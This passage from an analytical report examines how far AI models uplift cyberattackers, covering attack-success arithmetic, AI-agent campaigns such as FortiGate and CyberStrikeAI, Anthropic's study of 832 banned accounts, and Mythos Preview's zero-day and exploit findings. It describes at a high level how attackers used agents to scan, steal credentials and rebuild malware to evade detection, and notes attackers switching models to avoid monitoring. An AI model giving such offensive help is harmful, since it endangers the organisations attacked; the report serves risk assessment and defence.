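The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses p = 0.005, the success rate of the hypothetical attacker without AI in the chain model.

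| Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.05 | about 5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | about 39% |
| 600 | 3 | about 95% |

An attacker who would probably fail in ten attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in 600, even if each attempt is no more likely to work. The 600 firewalls were successful breaches, not attempts like the 600 in the table. AWS doesn't say how many devices the attacker tried. At a success rate of 0.005, breaching 600 would take about 120,000 attempts, which is plausible for software that scans the internet but impractical for a person typing passwords.

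Cost matters as much as skill here. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker with a budget B can make B/c attempts and expect Bp/c successes. Cutting the cost of an attempt to a tenth therefore adds as many expected successes as making each attempt ten times as likely to work. Most tests of dangerous capabilities, including planning benchmarks, give a model a task and record how often it succeeds. They measure p, so they can miss uplift that comes entirely from a lower c.

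By the same reasoning, an attacker may lose little by abandoning hard targets. Suppose someone has 1,000 hours. Attacking an easy target takes one hour and succeeds one time in 200, so the attacker can expect five successes. Attacking a hardened target takes 100 hours and succeeds one time in five, so the attacker can expect two. If all victims are worth the same, even an attacker with the skill to breach hardened targets should choose the easy ones, though a spy who wants one particular ministry's files doesn't have that option. Abandoning hard targets is therefore weak evidence that the FortiGate attacker lacked ability, and the notes on failed attempts are much better evidence.

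### When attempts are not independent

The 95% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often wrong in computer security because one common fix can stop every attempt that relies on the same weakness. Suppose there is an even chance that all the owners have switched on a second login check, which makes every attempt fail. If they haven't, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01. The average chance per attempt is still 0.005, so the expected number of successes in 600 attempts is still three. But the chance of at least one success falls from 95% to about 50%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

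In practice, owners don't all apply a fix at the same time, so it usually protects some systems and leaves others exposed. Scale is therefore more useful than the example implies to an attacker who will accept any victim, though it doesn't help one who keeps trying the same protected system.

Anthropic gives an example of both in its September 2026 report on misuse. A Russian-speaking criminal, whom it calls GTG-50020, found one successful way to attack AI companies and repeated it against about thirty of them in roughly four days, with small changes for each. The attacker's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but they tried more than a dozen routes to it without success.

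Dependence can also help the attacker, since one success may lead to many others. AWS found groups of firewalls that seemed to belong to a single large organisation or to a company that manages networks for others. The 600 devices were therefore fewer than 600 separate successes, and an attacker who breaks into a network management company may reach many of its clients.

Speed matters because defenders need time to deliver a common fix. If an attacker makes r attempts an hour and defenders need T hours to respond, the attacker gets rT attempts before the response takes effect. An attacker who works ten times as fast gets ten times as many attempts, unless the defenders speed up too.

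### Why the arithmetic transfers poorly to biology

In biology, each extra attempt uses materials and can take months. About 6% of the novices in the Active Site trial finished the core tasks within eight weeks. A person with an independent 6% chance in each eight-week period would need 49 periods, or about seven and a half years, to have a 95% chance of finishing at least once. With the probability of 0.005 used in the table, it would take about 92 years. These figures cover only the trial's laboratory tasks, not a whole attack.

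Repeated attempts by one person are not independent either. A novice who has misunderstood the method will probably make the same mistake again, while one who works out what went wrong will do better next time. A model could help a novice work out what went wrong, but this help with adaptation would raise p, and the number of attempts would stay small.

Repeated attempts also raise the risk of discovery. If each attempt had a hypothetical 2% chance of being noticed and reported to the police, the chance of discovery over 49 attempts would be about 63%. People who break into computers in other countries also face some risk of discovery, but a failed login rarely gets them caught.

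The formula does apply to biology in one respect. A widely available model might increase the number of people who try, and attempts by unconnected people are closer to independent than repeated attempts by one person. A single successful attack with a pandemic pathogen could also do far more harm than thousands of stolen passwords, so even a few attempts matter. But any one attacker would still lack the easy repetition that made the firewall campaign possible.

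### Faster campaigns later in 2026

Several later cases were faster and took less human work. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes one Google reported that September. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used them to run a campaign that compromised thousands of other parties' login credentials in under six hours. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* quotes Google's researchers as saying the attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents to "plan, build, and execute" the campaign.

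The agents worked from prepared playbooks and dealt with errors as they arose, without waiting for an operator. The FortiGate attacker had been unable to do that a few months earlier, but the comparison is loose because the attackers and targets were different. According to the security news site CyberInsider, Google's researchers thought the campaign mattered for its speed and independence, and said the techniques were not new. The six hours apparently do not include the original break-in, and it is unclear who wrote the playbooks or how long that took.

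John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". The rT argument applies here, because a security team that needs a working day to notice and react cannot stop any part of a six-hour campaign.

Anthropic's September report describes people it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. The operator also searched online code collections in a similar way, and the two searches provided the way into most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic linked to that operator.

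Another affiliate broke into a business software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a third breach, the attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

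Anthropic says the operators often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from, and left the details to the model. Attacks on this scale depend on adapting to each company, because companies store their data in different ways. If a model can find the valuable data with little effort, an attacker can handle in bulk targets that once needed individual attention. The methods are still familiar, which fits the retrieval view, but "retrieval" alone would poorly describe the model's help.

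By autumn 2026, attackers could also download the sort of framework that GTG-1002 had to build. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are open-source systems for penetration testing, in which security specialists look for an organisation's weaknesses by attacking it with its permission. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports that ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub soon after criminals began to abuse it. In November, however, the FBI was still warning that it was spreading rapidly. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran it with cheap Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that investigators have found about 1,000 suspected attack servers since October, most hosting ARTEX or similar tools.

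CyberStrikeAI can divide an attack among 44 agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that an operator used it in October to check for weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. Attackers had used the tool in an earlier campaign against FortiGate devices. TrendAI, the security company that analysed the October attacks, said AI had given the attackers more workers but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

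Speed can be a misleading measure of these tools. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes a burst of 56 commands sent to Amazon's cloud in 141 milliseconds, during an intrusion that involved four accounts over 16 days. A model almost certainly didn't make 56 decisions that quickly, so ordinary software probably sent the commands as a batch. The number that matters for uplift is how many victims an attacker can hit in a week, which command speed doesn't measure.

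The frameworks can also be used inside a network after a break-in. Decipher describes an intrusion at an internet provider, investigated by Microsoft, in which an attacker using CyberStrikeAI was searching subscriber records within seven minutes of the first recorded command. When direct connections out of the network failed, the operation set up another route through one of the provider's own servers. Such cases come closer to the sustained adaptation that tests of whole attacks try to measure, though a person may have been guiding this one.

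In September, Google said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. In November, a newer edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent systems, and its title described this activity as having crossed "a significant threshold".

### More harm, or different attackers

Anyone who scans the internet can find a weak firewall, so a new attacker using AI may only breach one that an existing attacker would have breached later. In that case, AI changes who commits the crime but doesn't add a victim. Whether this happens depends on how many weak firewalls existing attackers already reach.

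Suppose existing attackers reach 90% of weak firewalls, and newcomers with AI independently reach 20%. Together they reach 1 − (0.1 × 0.8), or 92%, so the newcomers add only two percentage points, and existing attackers would have breached most of their victims anyway. If existing attackers reach only 30%, the total rises to 44%, and most of the newcomers' victims are additional. These figures are invented, but FortiBleed gives a hint about the real ones. It reached so many devices that the first 600 look like a small share of the weak firewalls available, which suggests that attackers were far from running out. Unless many of those devices became exposed only later in the year, newcomers had room to add victims.

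Breaking into a firewall also does limited damage by itself. Someone has to use the access to steal data or extort a ransom, and the supply of people who can do this may limit total harm more than the supply of breached firewalls. If so, an unskilled attacker who breaches 600 firewalls and doesn't know what to do next adds little harm alone. But the attacker can sell the access to someone who is good at the adaptive steps, and the attacker's own lack of skill then doesn't limit the harm. Greig reports that brokers in the FortiBleed campaign offered their access to ransomware groups.

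The ShinyHunters affiliates are better evidence of added harm than the FortiGate attacker. The collective was already known for large thefts, so AI didn't simply replace one set of criminals with another. Anthropic claims that AI has increased the scale and severity of this kind of crime, and in the 34-hour theft, agents found the way in and also did the later, more valuable part of the work. But Anthropic doesn't say how much the same people stole in a comparable period without AI, and they might have put in the extra hours themselves.

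A change in who attacks can matter even if the number of victims stays the same. Anthropic says an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, which makes it harder for investigators to tell a government from a lone criminal. A larger and less experienced group of attackers may also be harder to deter or negotiate with, and more likely to damage something by accident.

To measure the effect on total harm, researchers would need to follow a fixed group of exposed organisations over time and record how many were breached, how much each breach cost and whether the attacker used AI. On the present evidence, AI has probably added some victims among organisations with weak defences, but the number is unknown.

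## What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Companies usually publish their most striking cases. Anthropic calls the cases in its September 2026 report "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has found, and warns that they aren't typical. A June 2026 Anthropic study by Guru and colleagues gives a picture closer to ordinary misuse. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts in that period, but the study includes only those with records detailed enough to analyse.

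### From requests to techniques

The researchers used MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which has three levels, to classify what each account did. A tactic is a goal, such as getting into a network. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as phishing, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of it, such as sending a deceptive email with an attachment. Rees warns in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a guide for students, that the catalogue isn't a timeline, since attackers skip some tactics and return to others several times.

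Anthropic wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched the techniques in it to entries in the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 entries and all 14 tactics then in the catalogue. That is about 16.7 observations per account, and the median account used 16 techniques, so each technique was probably counted once per account, whether the account asked one question about it or worked on it for a month.

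The totals also depend on how MITRE defines its categories. *Updates* (2026) records that MITRE split "defense evasion", the largest tactic in the study, into two in April. The same accounts would therefore produce a different ranking of tactics today.

### A score made by addition

Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

risk score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

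Threat covers how clear the person's intent is, their technical skill, their efforts to avoid detection and any other intelligence about them. Vulnerability here means how far the model could enable the harm and how well the user's way of reaching the model suited automation, rather than the usual sense of a weakness in the victim's defences. Impact covers the actual or potential damage that investigators attribute to the model's help.

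Security analysts more often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Anthropic adds them so that it still notices incomplete cases. Suppose an account has written working malware, but nobody has seen it in use, so the account gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Multiplying the scores gives a risk of zero, while adding them gives 60, which is more useful to a company that wants to stop the attack before it starts.

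However, an account with 20 points in each part also scores 60, and its user may already be doing damage inside a victim's network. The total can't distinguish the two accounts. Guru and colleagues say that their scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The scores also don't measure uplift in the sense used here, because nobody estimated what each person could have done without the model.

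### Mostly preparation

Most accounts wanted help with building tools and keeping them hidden.

| What the account used a model for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | about 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

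Only 54 accounts used a model for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of all observations. Three other tactics that tend to come late in an attack were also uncommon: gaining higher privileges, removing data from the network, and damaging or disrupting systems. All four tactics together accounted for 8.7% of observations.

The planning view predicts roughly this pattern. Attackers used models heavily for work they could do in advance, and much less once they had to respond to an unfamiliar network. But the figure of 54 could have other explanations. Someone who never breaks into a network has no use for lateral movement, and Anthropic may have banned some people while they were still writing their malware. Others may have preferred to do the delicate work themselves, or switched to another company's model for it.

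No figure is available for how many of the 832 account holders ever got inside a network. If, hypothetically, only 100 did, then more than half of those who could have used a model for lateral movement used one. If 600 did, fewer than one in ten used one, and the planning view would be much better supported.

The study found some movement towards the later stages. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of models to find accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while their use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% to 56%.

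That last increase may be less dramatic than it sounds. When many scores are just below a cut-off, a small general rise moves many of them past it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), a rise of about six points in the average would produce the whole change. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and report that the most common techniques hardly changed over the year. Attackers were probably starting to use models for more of the attack, but most requests in the second half of the year still looked like those in the first.

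### What went with a high score

The 54 accounts that used a model for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. No other technique predicted a high score as well. Part of this gap may come from how the score works, because someone moving between a victim's machines has already broken in, and that would tend to add points for impact whatever the model contributed.

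Technical skill was a much weaker guide. A correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill is part of the threat score, so the researchers removed it from the score before comparing the two, and found a correlation of 0.28. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with its risk score. Squaring these figures shows that skill and the number of techniques each account for only about 7 or 8% of the variation in risk.

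According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled people in the sample used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic explains this small difference by saying that a model can now do the technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. If so, the least skilled have gained a great deal. But Anthropic gives no comparable figures for attackers working without AI, so its explanation is a plausible guess.

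Grading errors might also explain the low correlation with skill. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would usually pull the correlation towards zero. For example, an expert who delegates everything in short, careless messages might get a poor grade.

The selection of accounts could have a similar effect. If Anthropic tends to notice people who are either very skilled or very harmful, the sample will include experts who did little damage and beginners who did a lot, but few beginners who did little. Skill and harm will then look less connected among the banned accounts than they are among attackers in general.

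The type of access made little difference to risk scores either. People who used only the chat window scored about the same as people who used only coding tools, which is a little surprising because the scoring rules give extra points for coding tools. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so access to an agent was too common in this sample to identify the more dangerous users.

The espionage group GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics and received the maximum risk score, but several accounts rated low-risk used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to how it linked its techniques. They expect such linking to become the most reliable warning sign as ordinary criminals adopt the same techniques.

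This is based on few cases. Verizon, the American telecoms company, worked with Anthropic on an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 793 accounts over 11 months. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that under 1% of those accounts, or seven at most, had a high or critical rating. Nearly everyone in the "medium or higher" group was therefore medium, and GTG-1002 is the only top-scoring attacker whose methods the study describes at length.

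### Whether the techniques were known

All 13,873 observations matched a technique already in the catalogue, but this is weak evidence for the retrieval view because the result could hardly have been different. Anthropic recorded an observation only when it could match something to a catalogue entry, and the study included an account only if its record allowed such matching. Guru and colleagues don't say how many accounts they left out. Most of those probably had thin records and weren't doing anything inventive, but an attacker who used a technique missing from the catalogue would have been hard to include.

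The catalogue's entries are also so broad that exploiting a zero-day a model has just found can count as a known technique. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, describes a related problem in which defenders cover a large share of the catalogue's techniques but still miss many of the ways attackers carry them out.

The catalogue also grows. Harris (2025), in *MITRE Reveals “Detection Overhaul” In ATT&CK v18*, describes it as a record of tactics and techniques based on real-world observations, so MITRE can add a new kind of attack once people have seen it. In October 2026, MITRE added several techniques that involve AI. Rees's list of them includes prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model instructions that its owner didn't intend. A future study that uses the new version will count these as known techniques.

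In a talk listed on MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* page, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argued that attackers have largely used the same small set of techniques for years. The techniques of a sample of attackers who didn't use AI would therefore probably have fitted the catalogue just as well.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* contains a better test of the retrieval view, because the results could have contradicted it. For each of 9,897 observations of AI-assisted malware, Verizon counted how many known malicious programs already used the same technique. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by at most one known program.

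People who asked a model for malware were therefore nearly always asking for a kind of program that already existed in many versions. That is good evidence that most of this work was retrieval or adaptation. It is weaker evidence that AI gave them uplift, and could even be evidence against it, since someone who wants a common type of program may be able to get one without AI. But a beginner who knows that 55 such programs exist still doesn't have a working copy that suits the intended victim. Verizon's test also compares techniques, not code, so a clever new program for a common purpose would count as ordinary.

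Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". According to CGTN (2026), Verizon added that this assessment might already be obsolete, and its data did not cover Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with much stronger hacking abilities. Anthropic's September report has the same limitation, because none of the hacking operations in it used Mythos or the company's similarly advanced Fable models.

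Anthropic also cannot see what people do with other companies' models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched, so the study probably understates what the best attackers are doing. They would also be the most likely to attempt something new.

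### Who did the orchestrating

Almost everyone in the sample had access to known techniques, but the most dangerous attacker could combine them into a long operation. This conclusion about linking techniques together seems at first to favour the planning view, but a catalogue of single techniques can't show whether such a combination was new.

But, as in the espionage campaign, a combination may come from the scaffolding. The model's planning ability matters much more if the model itself chooses the next stage and changes course when something fails.

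The new details about GTG-1002 are mixed evidence. Guru and colleagues say that Claude adapted its approach when it encountered unexpected infrastructure. It also gathered and compressed tens of thousands of records, but a person directed the final download.

GTG-1002's operators chose the targets themselves, but other accounts may have given the model more freedom. Verizon's report, as quoted in the National Law Review, describes some of the more novel cases as ones in which "the agent makes executive decisions about the targets." An attack in which a model picked the victims and worked out how to reach them would be much better evidence for the planning view.

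Anthropic may already have the records to pursue this. The study counts a person who asks for a lateral movement script and runs it by hand in the same group of 54 as a person who tells an agent to find its own way through a network. The first person needs a model that can adapt known code, while the second needs one that can keep adjusting a plan. Separate figures for the two, with a note of how far each attack got, would be more informative than the group's average risk score.

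## AI discovery of previously unknown vulnerabilities

Most of the banned accounts used Claude for familiar kinds of work, but a few attackers have used models to search for zero-days. These cases are the hardest for the retrieval view to explain. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking group it calls GTG-10007, whose members probably lived in Changsha and included two computing undergraduates. The group's AI agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in one month, all from a single automated process aimed at network appliances, a category that includes firewalls.

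The agents studied a product's software, identified a possible flaw, wrote code to test it on a copy in the group's own laboratory, and revised the code until it worked. They could draw on a growing store of earlier findings, and they continued the research while the operators were away.

Anthropic says the group's own tests confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product, but it doesn't say how many of the dozen possible appliance vulnerabilities were real, or whether any of them got the group into a victim's network. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and some of its break-ins relied on weak or stolen passwords. The students weren't complete beginners. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

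There is now good evidence that models find new flaws and that some attackers use new flaws found or exploited with a model's help. Whether new flaws cause most of the harm is a separate question, and it matters most to the retrieval view. The available figures mostly suggest that they don't.

### New flaws in attackers' hands

The clearest case with real victims involves a lone French-speaking hacktivist, a hacker with political motives, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029. In spring 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist used an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, to gain an administrator's account on at least four victims' sites. Claude helped write and debug the code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic's account does not make clear whether Claude or the hacktivist first noticed the flaw.

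The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, so the new flaw may have given access to fewer than half of the targets. One of the worst thefts did not involve the flaw. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, through a search function that a campaign software provider had left exposed.

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular system administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google notified the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the campaign.

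Google's evidence for AI involvement was the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the script. Google nevertheless has high confidence that a model helped with both, partly because of the type of flaw. The developer had written an exception into the login check that contradicted the check's purpose. Traditional scanning tools would have missed this flaw because they look for crashes and known dangerous patterns, while a language model can compare what the code does with what its author seems to have intended.

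Other attackers in Google's report did work closer to retrieval. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them. Some attackers experimented with a plug-in that gives a model lessons from more than 85,000 past vulnerability reports, so that it approaches new code more like an experienced analyst. If that works, reports of old flaws help a model find new ones, which makes retrieval harder to distinguish from discovery.

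### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The attackers in Anthropic's report did not use the company's strongest models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's own tests of one of those models. They had it look for zero-days partly because a model that "finds" a published flaw may only be repeating its training data. A flaw that nobody has reported can't have been in that data, which deals with part of Kambhampati's problem of the rehearsed interview question, although the model may still have learned many similar flaws in other programs.

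The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed at a flaw, ran the program to check and tried again if the guess was wrong. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy reviewed the results. Apart from scale, GTG-10007 used much the same loop.

Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the fairer figure is the total cost, which a criminal group could easily afford.

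After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write a working exploit for it, and earlier models were much worse at that step. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits. When researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. These engineers could presumably read code, so their result is better evidence of what a programmer could do with the model than of what a complete novice could.

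The model found many flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layers of defence stopped it from exploiting any of them. It did better at gaining full control of a machine from an ordinary account on it. In nearly a dozen cases, it did so by combining two to four flaws.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report Anthropic published in May, says that the company and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's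 simulated network attacks.

Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% of the checked reports to be real flaws and 62.4% to be high or critical. If the unchecked reports are of similar quality, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are real flaws of high or critical severity.

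Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who has repeatedly checked these figures, reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the total had reached 26,153 by September. Anthropic's public ledger included only 2,736 of these findings, with 202 listed as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Because withdrawals outnumbered fixes, Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91% of its checked findings were real. But the withdrawals made up only 9% of the ledger, which is roughly consistent with that claim, and real flaws can be slow to fix. The share withdrawn could still rise, because most of the findings in the ledger were waiting for the software's maintainers.

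His criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Of the findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* is more dismissive, complaining that Anthropic won't release details and denying that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The Firefox experiment doesn't contradict that denial, because it compared only two Anthropic models, and tested them on exploiting flaws rather than finding them. If Schneier is right, attackers need Mythos less than the publicity suggests. GTG-10007's results with weaker models also support that conclusion.

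Neither critic disputes that models find many real flaws. Even if half of the serious findings turned out to be minor, thousands of serious ones would remain.

OpenAI's models reached a similar point within months. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI judged that its Astra model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and at first limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

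### Weaknesses in the mathematics

A software flaw is usually a mistake in one program, which the program's maker can correct. A weakness in a cryptographic algorithm, a mathematical method for keeping data secret or proving who sent it, is more serious because it affects every program that uses the algorithm, even carefully written ones.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering to protect against future quantum computers. Working with a human researcher, the model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematical structure. According to CyberScoop, this halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys, so they would have to be twice as long to give the same protection. The other attack is on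 a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in part of the internet's cryptography. Each company made its discovery independently. The problem is in the mathematics itself, so it is as old as the algorithms. The companies had told the US government and said there was no immediate threat to the public. NIST's newer standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to such standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

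This is the strongest evidence so far that models can find important weaknesses that generations of experts missed. The statement mentions no attacker who has used these weaknesses. But two companies reached such results independently, so a third could as well, and the companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Because the companies are withholding their methods, outsiders can't tell whether the models applied known forms of attack or invented new ones, so this case can't yet be counted for or against the retrieval view.

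### How much harm comes from new flaws

In its September report, Anthropic says that commentators pay too much attention to exploits. It accepts that AI could develop them on a large scale, but thinks the greater risk is that attackers can carry out every stage of an attack faster, against more targets and with fewer people. For example, a Russian-speaking espionage group, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. This required no new vulnerability, but it removes much of the time that defenders used to gain by detecting malware.

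Data on how attackers break into systems support Anthropic's judgement, although they mostly describe 2025. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. This was the first time in the annual report's 19 years that more breaches began this way than with stolen credentials. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the Google-owned firm's investigations of breaches, gives a similar figure of 32%. Voice phishing, in which attackers trick people over the phone, came second at 11%.

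Those percentages include both old and new flaws, so zero-days started at most about a third of these breaches, and probably far fewer. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise in exploitation to slow repair of known flaws. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws already used in attacks, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

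Nobody seems to have published the share of breaches that began with a zero-day, but a rough estimate is possible. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that among the flaws VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited in 2025, attackers had used about 29% on or before the day of publication. If an average zero-day caused as many breaches as an average known flaw, the share of breaches starting with one would be

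0.31 × 0.29 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. A spy may save a zero-day for a single victim, while a criminal may use one against thousands of organisations in a weekend. Attackers who use a zero-day well may also escape notice, and then the breach appears in nobody's figures.

The main evidence on the other side comes from ransomware. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks were first identified because someone was already exploiting them. Using that figure in the same calculation would give about 17%. But it counts flaws rather than victims, and most of a zero-day's victims may be breached after it becomes public, when the flaw is already known and other criminals can copy the attack.

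The proportions also vary widely with the kind of victim. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) found that 44.5% of attacks on customers' systems running on Google's cloud in the second half of 2025 began with flaws in other companies' software, mostly flaws that were already public. Among incidents that Mandiant handled in the same period across cloud and online business services generally, 83% stemmed from problems with identity, such as stolen passwords or tricked help-desk staff, and only 2% from exploited flaws. The two samples differ on whether flaws or passwords matter more, but neither suggests that attackers needed many new flaws.

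Stolen credentials are also useful after the break-in. Passwork, a company that sells password software, reports from Verizon's data that credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches but occurred at some stage in 39%. An attacker who breaks in with a zero-day may then spend a week using stolen passwords, so counting only first steps can overstate the zero-day's part in the harm.

More recent figures don't yet show a surge in zero-days. Garrity counted 495 flaws that were newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23% of them by the day they were published, down from 29% the year before. The number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number exploited rose by only 10%. Of 1,061 flaws publicly credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. They had exploited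 one of the 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing.

Garrity concludes that the danger has been exaggerated so far. His figures for published and exploited flaws support this, but the figure of 14 does not show how often attackers find flaws with AI, because the people credited with these discoveries are mostly researchers who reported them, and criminals don't report the flaws they find. VulnCheck also sells information about which flaws attackers exploit, so it has a commercial interest in the view that most flaws are not worth worrying about.

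In April 2026, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, predicted that models anyone can download would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. After that, he told Platformer in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, every ransomware criminal would be able to find and use new bugs without leaving traces for the police. The six months ended in October. In the attacks that investigators have described since then, such as those with CyberStrikeAI, the attackers still mostly looked for known weaknesses. But only two months have passed, and attacks that leave no traces might not become public, so the shortage of public cases is weak evidence that Stamos was wrong.

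AI may do more harm in the meantime through flaws that are already public. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Attackers can read a published repair to find where the flaw was, and a model can help them more quickly attack those who haven't installed it. Google Cloud saw criminals exploiting one flaw within about 48 hours of its publication. An organisation that took the median 43 days to repair it would have been exposed to attack for nearly six weeks.

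Project Glasswing makes this problem worse before it makes it better, because each flaw it repairs becomes a known flaw that attackers can use against anyone who is slow to update. Some volunteers who maintain open-source software have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they can't keep up.

### A new flaw from an old method

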